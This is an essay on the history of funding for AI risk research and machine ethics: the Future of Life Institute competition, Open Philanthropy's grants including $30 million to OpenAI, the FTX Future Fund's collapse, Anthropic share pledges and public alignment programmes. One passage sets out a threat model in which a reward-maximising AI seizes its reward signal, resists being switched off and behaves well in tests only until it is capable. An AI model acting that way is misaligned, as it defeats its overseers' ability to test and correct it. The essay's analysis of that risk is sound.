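In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run charity in Boston, for research on keeping AI beneficial. This was about twice what MIRI had received in donations over the previous five years. The institute's president was the MIT professor Max Tegmark, and its founders included Jaan Tallinn. The institute held an open competition for most of the money, so academics with no connection to MIRI or Oxford could now apply for grants to work on AI risk.

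The institute had just held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter, signed by many leading AI researchers, calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes Musk's reason for giving: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Peter Thiel had no such list of supporters when he first gave to the Singularity Institute in 2005.

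### The 2015 competition

The Future of Life Institute published its funding call on 22 January, a week after Musk's announcement, with first proposals due by 1 March. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million. Most grants would fund projects of up to three years, typically at $100,000 to $500,000 each, with larger sums for centres studying AI policy.

Projects had to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. The institute gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable, but a near-term problem could qualify if solving it was likely to be a first step toward solving longer-term ones. A computer scientist could therefore apply without having a particular view about superintelligence. The institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science, including ways to prove that a system has certain properties and to keep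 it under human control. It also listed machine ethics as a suitable topic under law and ethics.

The Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals* said that a good candidate for one of these grants would generally not be a good candidate for money from NSF or DARPA. The institute wanted to fund work that was too long-term, speculative or unusual for conventional funders. This fits the absence of public money for AI risk research before 2015, though it was a private charity's opinion of the agencies and not their own account. The institute also said it would reject proposals that simply relabeled existing research, and would stop paying for any it had approved by mistake.

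The review process was much like a public agency's. Anonymous outside experts, mostly professors with a few people from industry, read the proposals, and a panel of scientists ranked the finalists. Nearly 300 applied and 37 won. The winners shared about $7 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy under Nick Bostrom. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* adds that three other Oxford projects won money, so an established group benefited. But Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, also won a grant. He wanted AI systems to detect changes that their designers had not anticipated, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help.

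Owain Evans planned to work on systems that learn what people want by observing their choices. The usual algorithms assume that people choose as well as possible, so a system that observed someone putting off an important task might infer that the person did not care about it. Evans proposed to model procrastination, impulses and poor planning. Paul Christiano proposed a system that would do what a human operator would have done if consulted. This would take less of the operator's time than asking about every decision, but the system could do harm if it predicted the operator's decision wrongly. The other winners included a few machine ethicists, such as Wendell Wallach.

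### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy's staff had followed the competition from the start and read the first-round proposals with their adviser Dario Amodei, an AI researcher. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising projects unfunded. In May they told the institute to expect at least $1 million, and after attending the panel's meeting in June they settled on $1,186,000. This was enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

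Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives a further reason for the funding. The institute's call for proposals was the first formal one in the field, and good academics might lose interest in AI safety if their first applications failed. The institute also had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project used only the first year's money, so funding any short projects would leave some of the later money unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such restriction, and its staff also helped find short projects that could spread their spending over a longer period.

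Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the institute seemed to have overestimated how many first-round proposals were strong, and that it had an obvious reason to impress a possible funder. Finalists also learned that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although a full proposal could run to 15 pages. For a well-funded laboratory this was a lot of work for little money, and some leading institutions withdrew strong proposals.

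Open Philanthropy thought the low budgets might partly explain why the winning projects included so little deep learning. Its staff never got to ask the applicants who withdrew, so this is a guess. If it is right, the low budgets were a serious mistake, because deep learning is the basis of the AI systems the field now studies.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff look for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, meaning that more money or work could make a difference. Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March 2015, and its senior staff spent much more time on it in 2016.

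This was a large change for Holden Karnofsky, who had advised donors against the Singularity Institute four years earlier. Karnofsky (2016) explains in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he first came across the idea of AI risk in 2007 and wondered why so few experts worried about it. He guessed that they had good reasons, such as the distinction between tools and agents. But as he got to know AI researchers, saw how they received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and heard reports from Puerto Rico, he concluded that no academic field specialised in the question, which made the experts' lack of concern much weaker evidence than he had thought.

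In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued for spending more on AI risk. He gave at least a 10% chance that, within 20 years, AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, an estimate that now looks cautious. He worried most that people would misuse such AI or that it would cause an accident by pursuing a badly specified goal. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might take control of the signal and then try to avoid being switched off. It might behave well in every test only because it was not yet capable of doing this.

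Karnofsky also thought the field was short of money. Musk was by then concentrating on OpenAI, a new non-profit AI laboratory, and the government funders interested in the subject seemed to operate under "heavy constraints". Karnofsky's main doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so far in advance, but conversations about specific technical problems persuaded him that they could.

Karnofsky and his colleagues tried to test their views by talking to AI researchers, especially likely sceptics. They asked for 35 conversations and had 25. Most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, but this is only modest support for the decision, because most had not thought much about the subject and a few prominent people who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky also admitted that his closest advisers and other effective altruists might be reinforcing his views.

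### How officers choose grants

In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner describes a process that depends heavily on personal judgement. A program officer gets to know a field and hears about people who need money, usually without receiving a formal application. The officer first asks senior colleagues for permission to express "strong interest", so that nobody spends weeks preparing for a grant that has no chance. After a closer look, the officer seeks final approval.

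In 2017 Open Philanthropy added a rule for how much freedom its officers should have. Senior staff had to understand and support at least half of an officer's grantmaking. Up to 40% could go to grants they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more, and the officer could spend the remaining 10% with only basic checks. An officer needed to convince only a few colleagues, whereas a panel reviewed proposals at the Office of Naval Research, even though Paul Bello had a lot of influence there.

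This freedom suited what Open Philanthropy calls "hits-based giving". Suppose one grant of $1 million will certainly prevent 500 deaths, and another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and will otherwise achieve nothing. Their expected values are the same:

0.1 × 5,000 = 500

Open Philanthropy was willing to back projects that were more than 90% likely to fail. A funder who cares only about expected value should value a grant with a 10% chance of a large benefit as much as one certain to produce a tenth of that benefit, and should prefer the risky grant if its chance of success rises to 11%. Karnofsky argued that a funder backing such risky projects should not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, and should not try too hard to avoid conflicts of interest, because some of the best ideas may come from friends.

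The argument is reasonable for a donor who can afford many failures, but outsiders may be unable to tell a bad decision from an unlucky one for many years. Open Philanthropy also did not always work this way. Karnofsky wrote that it would not have joined the 2015 competition if nontechnical staff had been choosing the winners.

### Berkeley and the PhD fellowships

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy awarded the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the centre. Open Philanthropy (2016) hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps specialise in it, and would help establish the subject as a normal part of AI. Open Philanthropy's staff knew of no other mainstream academic as senior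 as Russell who was as focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI. The centre's possible topics included how a machine could learn values from text and video, and how it should handle vaguely defined terms such as "health".

Russell already had some funding, including $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from DARPA. He had also applied to NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy did not wait for NSF's decision, which was months away and might well have been a rejection. A researcher of Russell's standing could now hope for public money, but a private donor could act sooner and let him start recruiting.

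Open Philanthropy's staff also forecast a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers. They were evidently satisfied, because they renewed the grant in 2021 for about $12 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

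Open Philanthropy also paid for PhD students at many universities. It chose the first seven fellows in 2018 from more than 180 applicants, and by 2021 it reported 397 applicants for four places. The five classes from 2018 to 2022 had 40 fellows and cost an estimated $8.7 million. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) advertised up to five years of support, with tuition and a stipend of $40,000 a year.

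The fellows had to be interested in the long-term effects of AI, but they did not have to work on alignment and could decide for themselves which research would help most. Aditi Raghunathan, for example, worked on making machine learning provably reliable, while Noam Brown had built a program that beat top players at poker and later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI. Giving talented students this freedom probably brought in people a narrower programme would have missed, but it also meant some of the money supported research that made AI more capable.

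### $30 million and a seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy's largest early grant in the field was to OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in December 2015. OpenAI worked mostly on making AI more capable, though its stated mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely. It approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support of $10 million a year for three years. As part of the agreement, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. The two organizations announced the grant in March 2017.

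Open Philanthropy (2017) expected more benefit from its partnership with OpenAI than from what OpenAI would do with the money. Its staff thought that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. OpenAI had at first emphasised distributing AI broadly, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might become important to keep some breakthroughs secret.

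Open Philanthropy had unusually close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and consulted other organisations, including some that focused on safety, but no independent panel judged its grant to OpenAI.

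Hoffman calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that the money hardly mattered to OpenAI and that the real benefit was an endorsement from a respected safety funder. The endorsement probably was useful, but the money was also significant. Donors gave OpenAI about $137 million over its first four years, around a third of it from Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Open Philanthropy's grant is equivalent to more than a fifth of that total.

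### Did safety donors help start the companies they worried about?

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company to raise more money, and OpenAI has since become one of the leading AI developers. Some people who worry about AI risk now think the field's donors helped start a dangerous race. The evidence for this varies a good deal between companies.

DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the Singularity Institute's Summit, and he became their first major investor. Tallinn and Musk also invested early. All three invested their own money for profit, not as charity, but an organisation that warned about AI had introduced the founders to a crucial backer. The founders might have found someone else, but that would have been harder then than now because few venture capitalists were interested in AI.

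OpenAI was more than a year old when it received Open Philanthropy's grant, so the grant cannot have helped to start it. A better criticism is that the money sped OpenAI up. Such research depends partly on luck, so a laboratory that can afford more experiments is more likely to get an impressive result before it has to look for investors. Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would have raised money sooner or asked its wealthy founding donors for more. Their argument seems stronger to me, because OpenAI had no shortage of rich supporters.

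But if OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, the grant gave Karnofsky little leverage, and its value depended on what he could achieve by persuasion. Few details of what he achieved are public. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He defended the board seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage.

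Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had written Open Philanthropy's account of its grantmaking, joined the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within days. A majority of the board therefore had much less power over the company in practice than on paper.

The charge fits Anthropic better. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large investment round, and Moskovitz took part. These investors knew they were helping to start an AI company. The usual defence resembles Open Philanthropy's case for the OpenAI grant, which was that a few leading companies will largely determine how AI develops, so it is better if people who take the risks seriously run one of them. The drawback is that Anthropic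 adds another strong competitor, which gives the other companies a reason to hurry.

### The FTX Future Fund

Anthropic's largest early investor was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, which put in about $500 million in 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist, and for most of that year AI risk research seemed likely to have a second very large donor.

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 under Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to projects that might improve the long-term future. Its main areas included AI and pandemics. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute had taken more than seven months in 2015 to get from its call for proposals to its first payments. More than half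 of the FTX fund's grants and investments, but less than a quarter of the money, came through "regrantors", who received a budget from the fund and recommended grants on their own judgement.

By September the fund had committed about $160 million. In November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them because it had secretly lent billions of dollars of their deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

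Grantees who were waiting for money had to cut their plans or find another donor. The bankruptcy estate could also try to recover grants already paid and use the money to repay FTX's creditors. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a group of effective-altruist charities, later agreed to repay about $27 million. In 2024 the estate sold its shares in Anthropic for more than $1.3 billion.

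Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, invited grantees who had lost funding to apply for replacement grants, but they could not replace everything the Future Fund had been expected to give. The fall in Facebook's share price had reduced Moskovitz's fortune, and Open Philanthropy became more selective about grants meant to protect the long-term future. AI risk research again depended heavily on money from Moskovitz and his wife.

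Open Philanthropy has since tried to attract other donors, and gave this as its reason for changing its name. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much in the first ten and a half months of 2025. These figures cover all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, so only part of the new money went to AI.

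## How large were the two streams of money, and how often did they cross?

In 2015 the largest machine ethics grant, from the Office of Naval Research to Matthias Scheutz's team, paid $1.5 million a year, about as much as the $1.65 million spent by MIRI, the best-known AI risk institute. Ten years later, Coefficient Giving alone gave about $400 million to AI safety in a single year, more than 250 times the Navy's yearly sum. Machine ethics was funded mostly with public money and AI risk research mostly with private money, but AI risk donors also paid for some machine ethics, and government agencies have begun to fund alignment research.

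### The sums on a yearly scale

The grants lasted between two and six years, so a fair comparison has to divide each total by its length. The Andersons' first award, for example, comes to:

$110,631 ÷ 2 years ≈ $55,000 a year

MIRI lived on general donations, so its figures are for everything it spent in a year.

| Field | Money | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | NSF to the Andersons, first award | 2005–2006 | $110,631 | $55,000 |
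| Machine ethics | Army to Arkin | 2006–2009 | $290,000 | $97,000 |
| Machine ethics | NSF to the Andersons, second award | 2011–2015 | $76,243 | $20,000 |
| Machine ethics | NSF to Tufts | 2013–2019 | $949,924 | $158,000 |
| Machine ethics | Navy to Scheutz's team | 2014–2019 | $7.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Machine ethics | DARPA's ASIMOV programme (planned) | 2025 | – | $22 million |
| AI risk | MIRI's spending | 2010 | – | $645,000 |
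| AI risk | MIRI's spending | 2015 | – | $1.65 million |
| AI risk | Future of Life Institute's payments to research teams | 2015 | – | $2.6 million |
| AI risk | Open Philanthropy to Russell's centre | 2016–2021 | $5.6 million | $1.1 million |
| AI risk | Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | 2017–2020 | $30 million | $10 million |
| AI risk | Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants (estimate) | 2025 | – | $400 million |
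| AI risk | Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants (forecast) | 2026 | – | $1 billion |

Inflation changes little here. The Andersons' $55,000 would have been about $67,000 in 2015 prices.

The 2015 figure for MIRI, $1.6 million in income, comes from Open Philanthropy. Funding for the two fields had only recently become level. Peter Thiel's matching offer raised about $200,000 for the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2005–06, somewhat more than the Andersons and Arkin together received in a year. By 2009 the institute had a budget of $541,080, well above any machine ethics grant of known size from that time. The Navy's award brought machine ethics level, but Open Philanthropy's funding soon put AI risk research ahead again.

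The near-tie also makes machine ethics look larger than it was. Researchers at five universities shared the Navy's money, and an equal split would have given each university $300,000 a year. MIRI was only one part of AI risk research. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives total spending of $2.9 million for the year, 89% of it on research grants. Adding MIRI's spending brings the total to about $4 million, not counting the Oxford institute's other income. AI risk research was therefore probably at least twice the size of machine ethics by the end of 2015.

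On the other hand, a dollar probably bought more research at a university. Arkin's grant supported four students, while Georgia Tech presumably covered most of his salary. MIRI had to pay for everything itself. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, the same yearly sum as the Navy's project. This would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. But Open Philanthropy had strong doubts about the research and gave $500,000 instead.

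### Hundreds of millions a year

The best guide to recent totals is a 2026 survey of AI safety funders, though many of its figures are estimates. Its figure of $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is the sum of 226 public grants from two of the organisation's funds. The true figure could be higher, because Coefficient does not publish every grant, or lower, because one of the funds also covers other global catastrophes.

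The $1 billion for 2026 is a forecast. It is about as much as Coefficient gave to all its causes in 2025, so it implies very fast growth.

The survey's other funders together gave roughly $150 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was the largest and directed about $60 million, while Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million. Coefficient therefore supplied nearly three-quarters of the total, and the field still depended heavily on one couple's fortune.

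The survey's figures for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, but this total is much less certain. The $350 million for Longview is double what it seems to have directed in the first half of the year. The total may also count some money twice, because the funders give to one another. Not all of the money is for alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation's share, for instance, may include grants on biosecurity and on how AI affects young people.

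Military funding for machine ethics grew as well. The $22 million that DARPA planned for ASIMOV in 2025 is about 15 times what the Navy had paid Scheutz's team each year. Coefficient's AI safety grants were still about 18 times larger than DARPA's planned spending. AI risk research had donors whose fortunes grew much faster than a research agency's budget.

### Fortunes in AI shares

The next large donors to AI risk research may be AI companies and their owners. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board, owns 26% of the company, a stake that *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued at about $130 billion. The survey of funders lists no AI safety grants from the foundation in 2025 and estimates $250 million for 2026. That amount would make the foundation one of the field's largest funders, though it is only about 0.2% of the stake's value.

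Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after a sale at $83 a share that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of possible donations:

- Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company has promised to add one or three shares for each one they give, depending on how long they have worked there.
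- The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

All of this is in shares, so a one-dollar change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of the Public Benefit Fund by $847 million, more than twice what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. The first trade, at $111.50, valued the fund at $94 billion. Five days later the price briefly fell to $75.61 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*), which valued the fund at $64 billion. The price closed that day at $81.91.

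The founders' pledge shows the same effect in the other direction. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge using the latest private share price. Within a month, the offer price raised that value by about 40%, though the founders had promised nothing more. They could also reduce their pledges, which Anthropic described in its filing with the stock market regulator as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when.

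Little of this money can be given away yet, because many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let a donor give shares now and choose the charities later. These funds have no minimum yearly payout, so the money could stay in them for a long time. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, but he told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give most of their wealth away (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

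It is also unclear how much will go to AI risk research. Anthropic says much of its safety research will continue inside the company, and it has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use for the fund. Its recent commitments include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area and $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in charities. Some employees are effective altruists, who may well care about AI risk, but Pollard found that charities for animals and the very poor were also preparing for the same money.

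AI risk research has long depended on volatile fortunes, a problem that the collapse of FTX exposed. Pollard reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have moved their early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit so that they will not profit from it personally. If the stake ends up paying for Coefficient's grants, a fall in AI shares could hurt the field's largest funder and its newest funders at once.

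One advantage of the link to AI shares is that they should rise if AI advances quickly, so donors will have the most to give when the research is most urgent. But the shares could fall because of high borrowing costs or an accident that frightens investors, and neither would make the research less urgent. A funder that expects to need the money in a crisis would be wise to sell some shares beforehand.

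### Machine ethics in the 2015 competition

Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute paid for some machine ethics research. Applicants asked the institute for $105 million, and it awarded $7.1 million to 37 projects, three of which were clearly machine ethics.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, won $200,000 for a project with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong on building ethics into AI. They pointed out that most AI systems choose actions by their consequences, whereas people also consider rights, promises, intentions and the duties of particular roles, such as a parent's. The team planned to identify these factors using moral philosophy, surveys and machine learning on people's judgements. It would then decide how to weigh them using game theory and social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences. Unlike the Andersons,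 who relied on ethicists, Conitzer's team wanted to learn from people in general. The team wrote in the proposal's summary that it hoped the work would lead to "highly-advanced AI systems acting ethically", an aim that connected the project to the institute's concern with AI risk.

Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova won $275,000 to study groups of people and machines that make decisions together, for example in medical diagnosis. She proposed to treat ethical principles as constraints on what the group may choose. Some would be basic "laws", others would have priorities that depend on the context, and software would resolve conflicts between them. Because the effects of a machine's actions are often uncertain, the system would also limit the risk of breaking a basic law. Her proposal was close to the work that Arkin and Scheutz did for the armed forces. She also argued, as the Andersons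 had to NSF ten years earlier, that people would accept and trust machines more if the machines behaved as ethically as people do.

Daniel Weld of the University of Washington won $200,000 for "Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning". The three grants together came to:

$200,000 + $275,000 + $200,000 = $675,000

This was about a tenth of the competition's money. Wendell Wallach, a machine ethicist, received another $180,000 in a conference and education grant on keeping autonomous machines under control and developing them responsibly, which may not have paid for machine ethics. Including it raises the share to about an eighth.

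Other grants were close to the border. Stuart Russell received $342,727 for "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", which included inferring what people want from what they do and deciding how long a machine should think before it acts. This is alignment research, but a machine ethicist could reasonably have proposed it. Peter Asaro received $116,974 to study who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. Asaro had worked in machine ethics, but this project falls outside it because it is about law and people.

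These were substantial sums for a small field. Rossi's grant was larger than the Andersons' first two NSF awards combined, larger than the $250,000 that the Future of Life Institute gave MIRI for its main research project, and almost as large as Arkin's grant from the Army. Rossi told the institute that its programme filled a gap in international funding, which was probably truer for a researcher in Italy than for one in the United States, where the Navy was already paying for similar work. But even with Wallach's grant, the money came to less than $300,000 a year if spread over three years, about a fifth of what the Navy was spending. AI risk donors had become a source of funding for machine ethics, but not the main one.

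### Government money for alignment

Public money had occasionally reached AI risk researchers before, including Russell and Nick Bostrom. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation went further and called for research on the safety of AI systems that learn. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, for about nine projects a year. One of the divisions in charge of it, Information and Intelligent Systems, had given the Andersons their first grant.

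Open Philanthropy reports that it gave the NSF $5 million for its safety research programme, a quarter of the advertised $20 million. The arrangement took a year to negotiate, according to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a notice on an effective-altruist forum.

Parts of the call could have come from an AI risk researcher. Its examples of failure include systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is what alignment researchers fear. NSF also asked for ways to inspect the internal logic of a trained model, in case external testing misses something. Applicants had to say exactly what they meant by safety and how they would demonstrate it. Like the Future of Life Institute in 2015, NSF tried to keep out ordinary AI research relabeled as safety research, by excluding projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better performance.

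Open Philanthropy normally let its own officers find and choose grantees, but here it gave up most of that control. NSF ran the merit review and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe, read the anonymous reviews and see the researchers' later reports, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. In return, Open Philanthropy got a programme several times larger than its own contribution and access to researchers who might never have approached an effective-altruist foundation.

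The winning projects dealt less with very capable AI than the call might suggest. The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* lists the first eleven, which received about $1 million each on average. Most dealt with robots, self-driving cars, power systems or general methods for making learning systems reliable. A University of Virginia team, for example, planned to generate rare but realistic road situations in which driving software might fail, then use them to improve the software. Two projects were closer to the usual concerns of alignment researchers. A Harvard team wanted mathematical assurance that generative AI would behave as intended in the near and long term, and a team from UCLA and Illinois wanted ways to check and enforce safety limits on its output.

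This is a reasonable result for a public competition. Few American professors worked full-time on the risks of very capable AI in 2023, and many worked on safe robots. Reliability research may also help with more capable systems. But a donor who wanted $5 million to go entirely to AI risk would have done better to choose the projects itself.

DARPA and NSF have since planned a joint effort called AI Forge. It would offer universities roughly $750,000 to $3 million for projects lasting up to a year, according to Granted AI, a service for grant applicants. The agencies asked universities to describe their expertise by 22 June 2026, so these were early plans and the sums may have changed.

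Britain has funded alignment research more directly. In the summer of 2025 the government launched the Alignment Project with £15 million (about $20 million), according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs it. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. That works out to about £450,000 per project. Grantees could also get computing time and advice from the institute's researchers.

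The Alignment Project combines public and private money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists backers that include Canadian and Australian public bodies, private foundations, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. This was roughly $7.5 million at the exchange rate at launch, as much as the Navy spent on its entire moral competence project.

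AI companies had already funded outside research without a government intermediary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, a pool of more than $10 million to which Tallinn and several foundations also contribute. An independent organisation administers the fund. The British arrangement separates the companies further from the choice of projects because a public body runs the competition, but the companies still depend on the government's goodwill and the government wants their cooperation.

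The sums are still small beside private philanthropy. The full £27 million (about $36 million) is less than a tenth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, and much of it came from companies and foundations. The funding may not last, either. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

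## Did the funders shape what each field studied?

Funders probably had more influence on where machine ethicists applied their methods than on the methods themselves. In AI risk research, Open Philanthropy publicly doubted the value of MIRI's main research programme, but MIRI had other donors and continued it. Open Philanthropy had a larger effect on the field as a whole, because it paid for so much other work that MIRI's programme became a small part of the total. These conclusions are tentative, since nobody can observe what the same researchers would have studied with different funders.

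### Steering and sorting

A funder can steer research in four ways:

- by choosing some proposals and rejecting others
- by wording its calls so that researchers propose what it wants
- by attaching terms, such as milestones or a fixed scope
- by judging the results and deciding whether to pay for more

A donor who gives general support without issuing a call gives up control over the wording and the terms, but can still choose whom to fund and whether to continue. Public agencies can use all four controls, though they do not always use them firmly. For example, when the weights the Andersons had promised NSF failed, they replaced them with a logical rule, and the agency still gave them two more awards. The terms of their grant evidently did not require them to keep the original method.

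The rival explanation is sorting, in which researchers find funders who already agree with them. Plenty of evidence supports it. Yudkowsky had been writing about benevolent AI for at least four years when Peter Thiel made his matching offer, and Arkin had worked on military robots long before the Army paid for his ethical governor.

But a funder can change a field without changing anybody's mind. Suppose that a field has ten researchers, five on each of two topics, and that none of them ever switches. A funder then pays each of the five on one topic to train two students, who stay with that topic. Its share of the field rises from

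5 ÷ 10 = 50% to 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

A researcher's earlier interest in a subject therefore shows that the money did not change that person's agenda, but the money may still have changed what the field as a whole studied.

### What the Defense Department asked for

The best evidence on the wording of grant calls comes from the US armed forces. Widder and colleagues downloaded 46,175 calls from the US government's public grants database and kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department. They then discarded non-PDF files, which were mostly budgets and worksheets, leaving 7,187 documents.

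That was too many to read closely, so they used software to choose which to read. They built a searchable database and grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, usually because an agency had reissued the same call in a new year. They also used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together. They described their results as indicative and did not count how often each pattern occurred.

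They found that agencies often attach a military use to research they call basic. The Army Research Office asked historically Black colleges and universities for research on laser sensing, and mentioned that it could help aim field artillery. Another call offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", with a route to further money for applied work. A physicist could answer the Army's call without caring about artillery, but would have a better chance of getting the grant by mentioning it.

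Their other main finding is a pattern they call "one small problem". An agency praises a method for its past successes, points out that it fails under more realistic conditions, and asks for research to fix the problem. In a 2011 call in the MURI programme, for example, the department said it needed to understand ordinary people with emotions, but game theory describes how "emotionless geniuses" behave. In another MURI call ten years later, the department praised reinforcement learning for its success at chess and Go but questioned whether the method would work on practical problems.

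Paul Bello argued for the Navy's moral competence project on the grounds that existing systems lacked moral common sense, which fits this pattern well. But researchers in every field justify new work by praising what came before and pointing to what is missing, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of military influence. The military influence is in the choice of which gap to fill. A civilian agency could have funded much the same computer science using videos of people cooking, but when DARPA asked in 2010 for cameras that could recognise actions, its examples were a vehicle approaching a checkpoint and a person leaving a building.

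Influence also ran from researchers to the department. New techniques tended to appear in its calls shortly after they became prominent in academic work, though the department was sometimes reluctant to adopt them. MURI calls in 2017 and 2018 criticised deep learning for its "crippling fragility", and several calls ruled it out. By 2024 the department was asking for AI in applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science through its faculty fellowship programme. Widder and colleagues call this two-way process "mutual enlistment", which seems more accurate than saying that the military simply gives orders.

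The department also changed its reason for funding one of the fellowship subjects. In 2016 the neuroscience topic included devices connecting brains to machines, to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years the department wanted such devices to connect troops with AI systems, though a neuroscientist could have kept working on the same device throughout.

Calls alone can't show what research followed, so Widder and colleagues suggest studying contracts as well. A researcher may mention the battlefield in a proposal, win the grant and then do the work they had already planned. Finding out how often this happens would require comparing what researchers published before and after they took the money. There is some evidence of a real effect in the neighbouring field of language processing. Earlier work by a team that included Gururaja and Widder found that the Defense Department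 changed the course of that research when it moved from patient funding to a culture of benchmarks. The change in how the department judged results seems to have mattered more than the subjects it named.

### Eldercare and combat

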